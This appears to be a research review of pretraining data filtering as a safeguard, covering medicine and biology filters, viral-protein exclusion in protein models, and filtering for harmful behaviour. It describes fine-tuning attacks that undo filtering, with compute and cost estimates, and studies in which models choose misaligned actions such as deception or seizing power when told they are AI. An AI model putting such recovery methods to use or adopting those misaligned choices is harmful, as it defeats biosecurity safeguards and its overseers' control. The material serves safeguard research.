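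An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to shape each new update. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the ordinary and the opposing updates. When the two shared averages in a model with 113 million parameters, biology loss increased by 25.60 instead of 0.57. The shared version also did much worse at medicine, but nearly all of that extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

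To measure how many tokens recovery takes, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until its loss on other PubMed articles matched the unfiltered baseline's. The table gives the token counts in millions, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. They applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so the RMU column shows what unlearning adds to filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
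|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The twentyfold increase mentioned earlier was at the largest size, where token removal only roughly doubled the cost. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal multiplied the cost of document filtering by almost nine, but their document filter was less strict, which left more for token filtering to improve on. Their filter was set to balance missed documents against wrongly removed ones. Glarou and Jaggi estimate that such a setting for their own classifier would have left 15% of the medical documents in the data.

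DETER clearly resists this attack for longer than the filtered model, but the factor of 20 is imprecise because the filtered model needed so few fine-tuning steps. Each step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model's 0.10 million tokens are about two and a half steps, while DETER's 2.09 million are 51. If the filtered model had needed one more step, the factor would have been about 15.

Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once. Their three fine-tuning runs show how much the result varies with the order of the attack data, but not how much it would vary with a second pretrained model. The effect grows so much between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters that chance probably doesn't explain all of the growth. The change from 521 million to 1.03 billion is harder to interpret because they also weakened the opposing updates at the largest size, using three times the normal learning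 rate instead of five times.

DETER impairs knowledge of nearby biology, though much of the harm comes from the filtering itself. At 1.03 billion parameters, filtering alone raised the loss on correct answers to biology exam questions by 0.44, and DETER raised it by 0.59. The filtered model therefore assigns each token of a correct answer about 64% of the probability that the baseline assigns it, and the DETER model about 55%. For medical questions, the figures are 28% and less than 2%, respectively. DETER did more harm in the smallest model, raising biology loss by 1.01, about twice as much as filtering did. Loss on general web text hardly changed at any size.

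Developers can also start the opposing updates later in training. At 521 million parameters, starting after 60% of pretraining raised the training needed for recovery from 13.5 to 16 times that needed after filtering, but it also raised the increase in biology loss from 0.70 to 1.02. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model has to develop separate representations of medicine and biology before training can damage one without the other, and that larger models develop them earlier.

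It is unclear whether DETER makes medicine harder to learn. Before the attack, the largest DETER model's loss on PubMed text was 8.04 above the baseline's, compared with 0.21 for the filtered model, so some of its 51 fine-tuning steps may have only repaired predictions that training had deliberately ruined. This can't be the full explanation, since the model with RMU also started far behind, at 4.05 above the baseline, and caught up in about four steps. But DETER's results on medical exam questions are less impressive. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest models to 16 million tokens. The DETER model's medical answers stayed worse than the document-filtered model's throughout, but by the end they were about as good as those of the token-removal model, which had needed only a ninth as much fine-tuning to recover on PubMed text.

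### Whether protection grows with model size

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering works better at larger sizes, as do Roland and colleagues. Their evidence is fairly good for knowledge before any tampering. In both series, the computation that a filtered model effectively loses on the target subject grows with model size, while it loses little on retained subjects. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small baseline improves on every subject mainly by learning general features of language, which filtering doesn't affect. They suggest that as models grow, more of the baseline's improvement comes from facts about the subject, which a filtered model can't get elsewhere.

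Measuring the effect in computation exaggerates this trend, though. Loss falls more and more slowly as computation increases, so the same gap in loss corresponds to more computation in a large model than in a small one. Glarou and Jaggi also report the gap in loss itself, which changes little with model size for document filtering. On medical exam answers, it was 1.39 at 113 million parameters and 1.27 at 1.03 billion.

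Roland and colleagues' results at the largest sizes are also less certain than the rest. They trained three models per setting below 2 billion parameters, but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion. They also changed the training method between sizes. At the smaller sizes, only the baseline mixed subjects within a weight update, but at 5 billion parameters every model did. A check at 200 million parameters, with one run per setting, suggests that mixing affects the results. An unfiltered model trained without it had a compute ratio of only 0.76 on the special subjects, despite training on all of them. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM was unexpectedly good at the subject it was meant to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the change in mixing and mark their guess at the correct value with a dotted line.

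The studies' results on recovery under attack differ. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 512 passages per missing subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. Small filtered models regained much of the missing ability and large ones very little. But the baselines' training data grew with model size, while the attack dataset stayed the same. At 50 million parameters, the attack dataset contained about 22% as much text on a subject as the baseline had trained on, compared with about 0.2% at 5 billion. The attacker therefore had a roughly hundred times larger task at the top of the series, with the same amount of text. The results show that a small, fixed dataset is less useful against a larger model, but not how much data would be enough.

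When the attacker can use as much text as necessary, filtering alone doesn't become more resistant. In Glarou and Jaggi's series, its recovery cost fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens. The largest model had nine times as many pretraining tokens as the smallest, so the cost as a share of pretraining fell by a factor of about 12. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need a smaller share, whatever the safeguard. Only DETER's cost rose steeply in tokens. (Protein models have their own scale trends, which depend on the kind of data removed.)

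### Why 0.10 million tokens was enough in one study and 305 million was not in another

According to Glarou and Jaggi, about 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning overcame filtering in a model with 1.03 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 305 million tokens, and the models still performed worse than the baseline. The token counts differ by a factor of about 3,000, although both studies used document filters and fine-tuned on relevant scientific papers. The table also includes Roland and colleagues' filtered models, which help to explain the difference.

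| | Glarou and Jaggi | O'Brien and colleagues | Roland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Medicine | Biology related to biological weapons | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp |
| Text removed | 20% of tokens | 8.42% of pretraining documents | About 0.75% of tokens |
| Parameters | 1.03 billion | 6.9 billion | 50 million to 5 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | About 20.6 billion | 550 billion | About 1 billion to 100 billion |
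| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.10 million | About 305 million, in two passes | About 0.5 million per subject, in up to 200 passes |
| Share of pretraining | 0.0005% | 0.055% | 0.05% to 0.0005%, counting one pass |
| Measure | Loss on unseen PubMed articles | Correct answers on WMDP-Bio | Loss on unseen text from the same sources as the training data |
| Result | Level with the baseline | Below the baseline | Little recovery in the largest models |

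The length of pretraining explains some of the difference. The Deep Ignorance baseline was trained on about 27 times as much text, so there was more to catch up with. But even as a share of pretraining, the two amounts of fine-tuning differ by a factor of about 110.

Model size is a poor explanation, because the number of tokens needed to undo filtering fell slightly with size in Glarou and Jaggi's series. If that trend continued, a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters would need even fewer tokens. The attacks also used different optimisers, but this probably accounts for only a small factor. When Glarou and Jaggi trained and attacked models of 113 million parameters with AdamW, the more common optimiser, recovery took 0.27 million tokens instead of 0.13 million.

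The filters may matter more. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, a broad subject, but deliberately kept neighbouring topics such as public health, psychiatry and veterinary medicine. Their filtered model started only 0.21 behind the baseline on PubMed text, so it had little to recover. O'Brien and colleagues targeted a narrower subject but also removed much of the ordinary biology around it.

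The filtered models probably caught up this quickly mainly because catching up was measured on PubMed text. Two or three weight updates can teach a model the style of a PubMed article but hardly any medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's baseline had trained on educational web pages, so it was not especially good at predicting journal articles, and the filtered model could match it by adapting to their style. For all but the largest size, Glarou and Jaggi also checked medical exam answers at the point where the filtered model matched the baseline on PubMed text. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on correct answers was 1.37 above the baseline's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards, so it had become slightly worse at the questions despite catching up on the text. The two smaller filtered models also failed to improve on the questions.

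On a measure closer to WMDP-Bio, the attack with about 0.10 million tokens therefore did not restore the missing knowledge. WMDP-Bio is less sensitive to style, and style was also less of an advantage in the Deep Ignorance experiments because the filtered models there had already trained on many scientific papers during annealing.

Roland and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also measured loss on text, but their general training data included scientific papers in the same format as the papers on the target subjects, so a model couldn't gain much by learning the format. Their baseline had also trained on text from the same sources as the test. Under these conditions, training on half a million tokens, repeated many times, improved their largest filtered models only slightly, although a fifth as many tokens had been enough in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. The comparison is only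 suggestive, because the experiments also differ in their subjects and in the amount of text removed.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because Glarou and Jaggi compare their attacked models with the original baseline, while O'Brien and colleagues may have meant the fine-tuned baseline.

An experiment on the existing Deep Ignorance models could separate the effect of the measure from that of the other differences. Researchers would set aside some of the papers on the target subject, fine-tune the main filtered model on the rest, and record its loss on the held-out papers and its WMDP-Bio score every few steps. They would compare both with the original baseline's. If the loss matches the baseline's within a few million tokens while the score stays far below, the measure explains most of the gap. If the loss also takes hundreds of millions of tokens to catch up, the cause must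 lie in the models, the filters or the baselines' training data. The weights are public, and the first few million tokens of fine-tuning should take well under an hour on one processor.

The reverse test is to continue fine-tuning Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models until their medical answers, not just their predictions of PubMed text, match the baseline's. Researchers could first fine-tune the filtered model and the baseline on the same journal articles about an unrelated subject, such as geology, to remove the advantage of learning the style. The number of medical tokens still needed would then be a much better estimate of how much medical text it takes to teach a filtered model the missing subject.

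## Protein language models trained without viral sequences

The experiments on text don't establish exactly which knowledge a filter removed, or whether a recovered score reflects knowledge of the subject or only the style of writing about it. Both are easier to determine in models trained on biological sequences, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. Filtering is also the usual safeguard when developers publish these models' weights.

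### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard types. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. Meta trained its ESM-2 models, for example, to predict hidden letters in a string from the letters around them. To do this well, a model has to learn patterns that evolution has left in proteins, such as which positions tolerate change.

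Researchers use such models to predict whether a mutation will impair a protein, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the new letter and the original one. Genome language models do much the same with the four letters of DNA. One of them, Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained to predict the next letter in a sequence.

These abilities could help with vaccine design, but they might also help someone alter a dangerous virus. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of the training data, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a US government list of dangerous agents and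 toxins.

### What the missing baseline costs for Evo 2

Brixi and colleagues confirmed that Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and found no correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. They took both results as signs that the exclusion had worked, but warned that further training might circumvent it.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on a small set of excluded genomes. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model that guesses at random among the four DNA letters has a perplexity of 4.

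Black and colleagues tested the models on excluded genomes that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. Median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the model fine-tuned on excluded data. With only 12 test genomes, the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues had also shortened the model's context window to save computing power, and they suspect that this damaged the model. If it did, some of the improvement may come from repairing that damage.

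The model fine-tuned on excluded data also did slightly better than the original and the control on a prediction task about a virus it had never trained on. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the other two did no better than chance. A specialised tool scored 0.8.

Fine-tuning on excluded data therefore seems to have improved some abilities, but nobody knows how much of the filter's effect it reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2. Fine-tuning would have closed 85% of the gap if an unfiltered version had a perplexity of 3.5 on the test genomes, but only 21% if that version had a perplexity of 2.5. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) used ESM-2 as an unfiltered comparison for Evo 2, but ESM-2 is a protein model and differs from Evo 2 in much more than its filtering.

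### Nested exclusion sets

Maiwald and colleagues provided the missing comparison for protein models in October 2026. They trained 23 models from scratch with the ESM-2 design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens, each a single amino acid. The data came from UniRef50, a collection of about 50 million proteins, each representing a group of similar proteins.

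The filters form a nested series, in which each wider filter removes everything that the narrower ones do.

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins of human-infecting viruses | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar sequences | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

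The first three filters follow the species labels in public databases. For the widest filter, Maiwald and colleagues used a program that aligns two sequences and counts matching letters, and removed any protein at least 30% identical to a viral one over most of its length. This matters because proteins from other organisms can resemble viral proteins closely enough for a model to learn about viral proteins from them.

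These rules define the target more precisely than a text classifier can. A fact about medicine can appear in any wording, so a classifier makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford used labels from Claude Sonnet 4 to train their document classifier, which reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.94 on web pages. Their token classifier reached 0.89. For proteins, anyone who applies the same threshold to the same database will get the same list of sequences. Researchers can also measure similarity to the test questions and remove near-copies from the training data. Maiwald and colleagues did this for every model, at a threshold of 80% identity.

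Because the sets are nested, a researcher can also compare two filtered models and know exactly which sequences make up the difference.

Deciding which sequences to remove still takes some judgement. The 30% threshold is a choice, and about four-fifths of the sequences that the widest filter removes are not labelled as viral. The "human-infecting" category covers every family with at least one member that infects people, so it includes many viruses that don't. Even a clear definition of viral proteins doesn't establish which ones are dangerous, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects their scores to biological risk.

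### Larger effects in larger models

Maiwald and colleagues tested the models on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that none of the models had trained on. They hid one amino acid at a time and calculated the loss in nats (natural-logarithm units). They also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

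The table shows how much each score changed relative to the unfiltered baseline of the same size. (The caption of the corresponding table in the paper has the sign of the loss reversed. An increase means worse predictions.)

| Parameters | Viral loss, all viral proteins removed | Viral loss, similar sequences also removed | Correlation on viral mutations, all viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|---|
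| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | +0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | +0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | +0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | +0.259 | −0.124 |

At 3 billion parameters, the model trained without viral proteins assigns the correct amino acid about 84% of the probability that the baseline assigns. Removing similar sequences as well lowers this to 77%. The changes in correlation are statistically significant only at the two largest model sizes.

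At every size, the models trained without viral proteins had a non-viral loss within 0.008 nats of the baseline, a difference of less than 1% in probability. Their ability to predict mutations in non-viral proteins also hardly changed. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. On non-viral mutations, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

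These results are better evidence than the text experiments that filtering's effect grows with scale. The gap in loss barely changed with size in Glarou and Jaggi's series, but it grows here because the baselines learn more about viral proteins as they get larger. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

Leaving the similar sequences in the training data makes no measurable difference at 8 or 35 million parameters, but at 3 billion it reduces the filter's effect by a third. The larger model seems better at learning about viral proteins from their non-viral relatives, which supports the worry that a capable model might infer removed material from the remaining data.

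At 650 million parameters, the filter's effect grew with longer training. The gap in viral loss widened at every check, from 0.038 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.107 after 150,000. These losses were measured on a separate, larger set of held-out proteins. Meta trained the original ESM-2 for 500,000 steps, so a full-length run would probably show a larger effect.

On the same held-out proteins, the unfiltered model had a loss of 2.19 on viral proteins and 1.97 on non-viral ones, so viral proteins are harder to predict even for a model that has trained on them. With the widest filter, the difference between viral and non-viral loss grew from 0.22 to 0.36. Filtering therefore caused only about 40% of the 0.36 difference, but without the unfiltered model for comparison, someone might attribute all of it to filtering. Evo 2's poor scores on excluded viruses are hard to interpret for the same reason.

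### How one viral family dominates the average

In the largest model trained without viral proteins, a single family, the retroviruses, accounts for about 77.5% of the total increase in viral loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. Retroviruses make up only 18% of the viral test proteins (926 of 5,161).

Hardly any family therefore has an increase close to the average of 0.173 nats. If the 77.5% share holds for the whole test set, the increase is about 0.75 nats for retroviral proteins and 0.05 for other viral proteins. At those values, the filtered model gives the correct amino acid less than half the baseline's probability in retroviral proteins and about 95% of it in the others.

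The average also depends on how Maiwald and colleagues built the test set. They sampled separately from groups such as human-infecting viruses so that each would have enough test proteins. As a result, retroviruses make up 18% of the test proteins but only about 3% of the viral sequences the filter removed. Weighting the two estimates by those shares of the removed data lowers the average increase from 0.173 to about 0.07 nats.

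The results on mutations are less lopsided but less certain. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six sets of laboratory measurements for retroviral proteins, compared with an average of 0.124 over all 31 viral sets. Retroviruses are the only family for which the fall is clearly distinguishable from chance. The correlation fell by 0.294 for another family, but that family has only three sets.

Maiwald and colleagues found that the filter did the most harm where the baseline was best. The largest baseline's loss was 1.05 nats on retroviruses, its best family, and 1.64 on the next-best. A filter can't remove an ability the unfiltered model never had, and ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, so filtering a better model might affect more families. A developer worried about a particular family can learn little from the average across families about whether the filter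 gives any protection.

At 650 million parameters, the narrower filters, which removed only some viral families, left the model's loss on other viral families almost unchanged. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but increased the loss only 1.6 times as much. A developer could therefore remove a few families and keep most of the model's usefulness for research on other viruses.

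### The cost of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins. Because they compared the models with the original baselines only at intervals, each estimate of the fine-tuning needed for recovery is a range.

The table shows the compute needed to recover the loss on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses, starting from the models trained with the widest filter. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. The last two columns follow from the compute figures and the training settings.

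| Parameters | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 | At most 0.13 billion | At most 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The most expensive recovery in the study, at the largest model size, took 14–24 exaFLOPs, or 12–20 hours on one H100 processor ($47–79 at $4 an hour). The ability to predict mutations returned after 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs, and performance on some groups of viral proteins recovered much sooner than on the group in the table.

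An attacker can bring a filtered model up to the baseline with little compute, mainly because the models are small. All viral proteins together make up 0.88% of the data, so if they are of average length, the baseline processed about 2.8 billion viral tokens in pretraining. The largest filtered model needed 28% to 47% of that number to catch up, so the attacker had to repeat a substantial part of the missing training.

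Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of reversing the filter could become an obstacle for much larger models. If the cost kept rising in proportion to model size, it would be roughly $1,500–2,600 for a protein model with 98 billion parameters, the size of the largest ESM3. This crude extrapolation leaves out the cost of finding data, but it suggests that computing costs alone would not stop a well-funded attacker.

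The protein models' recovery seems to be more than superficial. They also regained their average ability to predict mutations, although they stayed below the baseline on a few individual sets of measurements. In contrast, the text models in Glarou and Jaggi's study could match the baseline's loss on journal articles while still doing worse on medical questions. When Maiwald and colleagues gave the recovered 3-billion-parameter protein model and its baseline the same further training on laboratory measurements, the two finished within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations.

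Fine-tuning the filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins alone, much as a drug company might, raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original baseline. On a second, unrelated collection of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

Harmless fine-tuning can therefore restore part of the lost performance without any viral data. Much of the gain probably came from learning the prediction task, since the baseline improved too, but a user benefits from the higher score either way. After the same fine-tuning, the filtered model was still 0.091 behind the baseline, compared with 0.116 before.

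### Why the share of pretraining rose with size

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in text models built on the GPT-2 design.

The number of tokens the protein models needed clearly rises with model size up to 650 million parameters. Above that, the ranges in the table overlap, so the loss measurements can't show whether the largest model needed more tokens than the second largest. It certainly needed more compute, because each token takes 4.1 times as much to process at that size. The mutation results give some support for a further rise in tokens, from 0.13–0.26 billion to 0.26–0.39 billion.

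Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups set the length of pretraining. The share is *R*/*D*, where *R* is again the number of tokens needed for recovery and *D* is the number of pretraining tokens. Maiwald and colleagues kept *D* the same for every model, so the share rises whenever *R* does. Rathi and Radford increased *D* in proportion to model size, so the share falls unless *R* grows at least as fast as model size.

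This difference alone could reverse the trend. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, *R* in the protein models grew two- to fivefold, while model size grew 20-fold. If *D* had also grown 20-fold and *R* had grown as it did, the share would have fallen to between a tenth and a quarter of its starting value. But *R* would probably have been different too, because the filter's effect grows with longer training.

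The denominator can't explain everything, because *R* itself fell slightly with model size for document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's series. Maiwald and colleagues had expected *R* to fall with size in protein models too, since larger models learn more from each step of fine-tuning. The larger protein models did learn more per step, but they also started further behind, which more than cancelled the advantage. In the text models, the starting gap hardly grew with size.

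The attacks also differed in their learning rates. Rathi and Radford chose the rate that led to the fastest recovery for each model, while Maiwald and colleagues used one rate for all sizes. If that rate suited the small models better, it would have exaggerated how much harder recovery becomes as models grow. Tuning the rate for each protein model would test this explanation, and training a second protein series with *D* proportional to size would test the effect of pretraining length. Maiwald and colleagues have not released their weights, so other groups would have to train their own models for either test.

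## Filtering for behaviour rather than knowledge

The filters described so far remove a subject from the training data, and the tests measure how much the model still knows about it. Developers also filter training data to change how a model behaves, for example to stop it from insulting people, complying with harmful requests or pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Researchers call a tendency to behave in a certain way a propensity. A propensity may not depend on any particular fact, so the results for biology may not apply to it.

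Doubts about removing a propensity predate the work on missing knowledge. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues reported that further pretraining on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that prompts could still bring it out. Those models had already learned from toxic text, which later researchers left out from the start.

### Training only on harmless text

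Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same data. They rated web documents for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5, and gave every model instruction tuning that included refusals. All the models then refused most harmful requests. To see whether the refusals would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The results were:

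- 38.8% for the model trained on the raw data;
- 43.8% for the model trained only on documents rated 0;
- 33.6% when they added versions of the documents rated 1 to 3, rewritten to explain the risks;
- 25.1% when they also turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request;
- 20.0% when they also added educational texts about why the behaviour is harmful.

Filtering alone raised the rate by five points, while the three additions lowered it by almost 24, so the evidence that the additions help is stronger than the evidence that filtering does harm. The experiment also doesn't show that a model needs the original harmful text, since all three additions present the material in a safer form. Another technique tags harmful passages during training and steers the model away from the tag when it generates text. This lowered the rate to about 8%, but anyone with the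 weights can leave out the steering.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced the additions at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model that never received them, which was trained only on harmless text, was the least safe before instruction tuning, and the models that received them after 20% or 60% were the safest. General weakness is unlikely to explain the first model's lower safety, because it averaged 36.1% on seven ability tests, compared with 35.6% to 37.2% for the others. Models that received the additions later also saw less of the added text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity.

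The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed text on one scientific subject and was not designed to catch abuse, fraud or violence. Sam and colleagues nevertheless treat training only on harmless text as equivalent to this filtering.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of raw toxic text. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan in shares from 0% to 25%. The datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each.

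They then steered the models by shifting their activations away from a direction associated with toxicity during text generation. The table shows an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 100 for responses to prompts from Toxigen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. It also shows the loss on general web text, where a higher loss means more damage to the model.

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
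|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model, so comparing the two at the same strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. It still has an advantage when the damage is taken into account, because weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with a much smaller rise in loss. When 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data, steering became less effective, though still more effective than on the clean model.

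The toxic text also helped with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.86 and the 10% model 27.45. After fine-tuning on example answers, the difference was much smaller, with the clean model at 39.27 and the 10% model at 37.62.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so their directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

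*E*ᵢ = max over all other concepts *j* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|.

Steering an activation by α against the toxicity direction *v*ᵢ changes its component along an unrelated direction *v*ⱼ by −α(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ). The more the two directions overlap, the more steering against toxicity disturbs the unrelated feature. In tiny networks trained on artificial sequences, adding more examples of a rare pattern made it less entangled.

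The evidence from the language models is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the activations were, on average, only about 0.9 percentage points more accurate at detecting toxicity in a model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model. Li and colleagues didn't compare 4chan with an equal amount of harmless forum text, so some of the benefit might come from the additional text or its informal style.

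The result is less encouraging for open-weight models than the paper's title suggests. A user can switch off steering, which would leave a model more toxic than one trained without 4chan data. DPO changes the weights, so the downloaded model would keep its benefit, but the experiment doesn't establish how much further fine-tuning it would take to undo it.

### Fine-tuning a model filtered for harmful text

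O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know why filtering worked for biology but not in these experiments. They took two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for about 1,200 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 other harmful requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

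On average, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and they were much more vulnerable to prompts containing worked examples of compliance. Circuit breaking was effective in these tests, although it had failed quickly under fine-tuning in the biology experiments. O'Brien and colleagues warn that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

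### Why facts and behaviour might differ

Maini et al. and Li et al. suggest that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien et al. speculate that this is true only of propensities. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. But complying with a request takes no precise knowledge, and a model could learn it from almost any text in which one person helps another.

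If behaviour has many sources, removing the harmful text should leave much of the behaviour in place, and a few examples should restore the rest. The results fit this fairly well. The model trained without 4chan still scored 41.40 for toxicity, although C4 is not perfectly clean. Filtering also gave little protection against training on 3,900 examples of compliance, whereas the filtered biology models were still behind after hundreds of millions of tokens.

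If a model also needs examples of bad behaviour to avoid it, the same safety training should work less well on a filtered model. The steering and DPO results support this, and Maini and colleagues' results support it weakly. But a model can learn to refuse questions about something it hardly knows. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions without refusing many others.

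The biology and behaviour results are also hard to compare directly, because the behaviour experiments used smaller, instruction-tuned models and scored compliance instead of correct answers. A better test would be to give the Deep Ignorance baseline and filtered model the same instruction tuning, fine-tune both to comply with harmful requests, and then ask them about the filtered subject. If the explanation is right, both should comply equally often, but the filtered model should get more answers wrong.

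### Removing and adding text about AI

Much online text about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on it might behave the same way when told it is an AI, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. The paper, which O'Brien co-authored, uses the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model with a new midtraining stage as its baseline.

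Keyword lists were used to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other non-human intelligences from the filtered model's training data. This removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which were replaced by repeating other documents. Further models were trained on the full data plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

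The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, but not like those in the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. Tice and colleagues averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the answers, so guessing would score 50%.

They then gave all the models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices when the prompt tells the model that it is an AI.

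| Training data | Articles, before post-training | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
| Unfiltered, aligned examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
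| Filtered, aligned examples throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 8.8 |

Filtering changed behaviour here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it works only for knowledge. Before post-training, it lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article scenarios and 18 on the textbook scenarios. After post-training, the differences were 10 and 13 points, but only 4 to 5 when the prompt did not mention AI.

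The order of the answers may explain some of the original 14-point gap, because the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position. On most prompts, the models chose the first answer 40% to 60% of the time. If the unfiltered model chose by position on a fifth of the questions, enough for it to choose the first answer 60% of the time, this would explain about four of the 14 points.

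Filtering may have worked because text about AI also provides knowledge. A model prompted to answer as an AI has to predict what an AI would do, and it learns this partly from descriptions of AI systems. However, the model trained without those descriptions scored higher than the baseline on a test of manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to chance.

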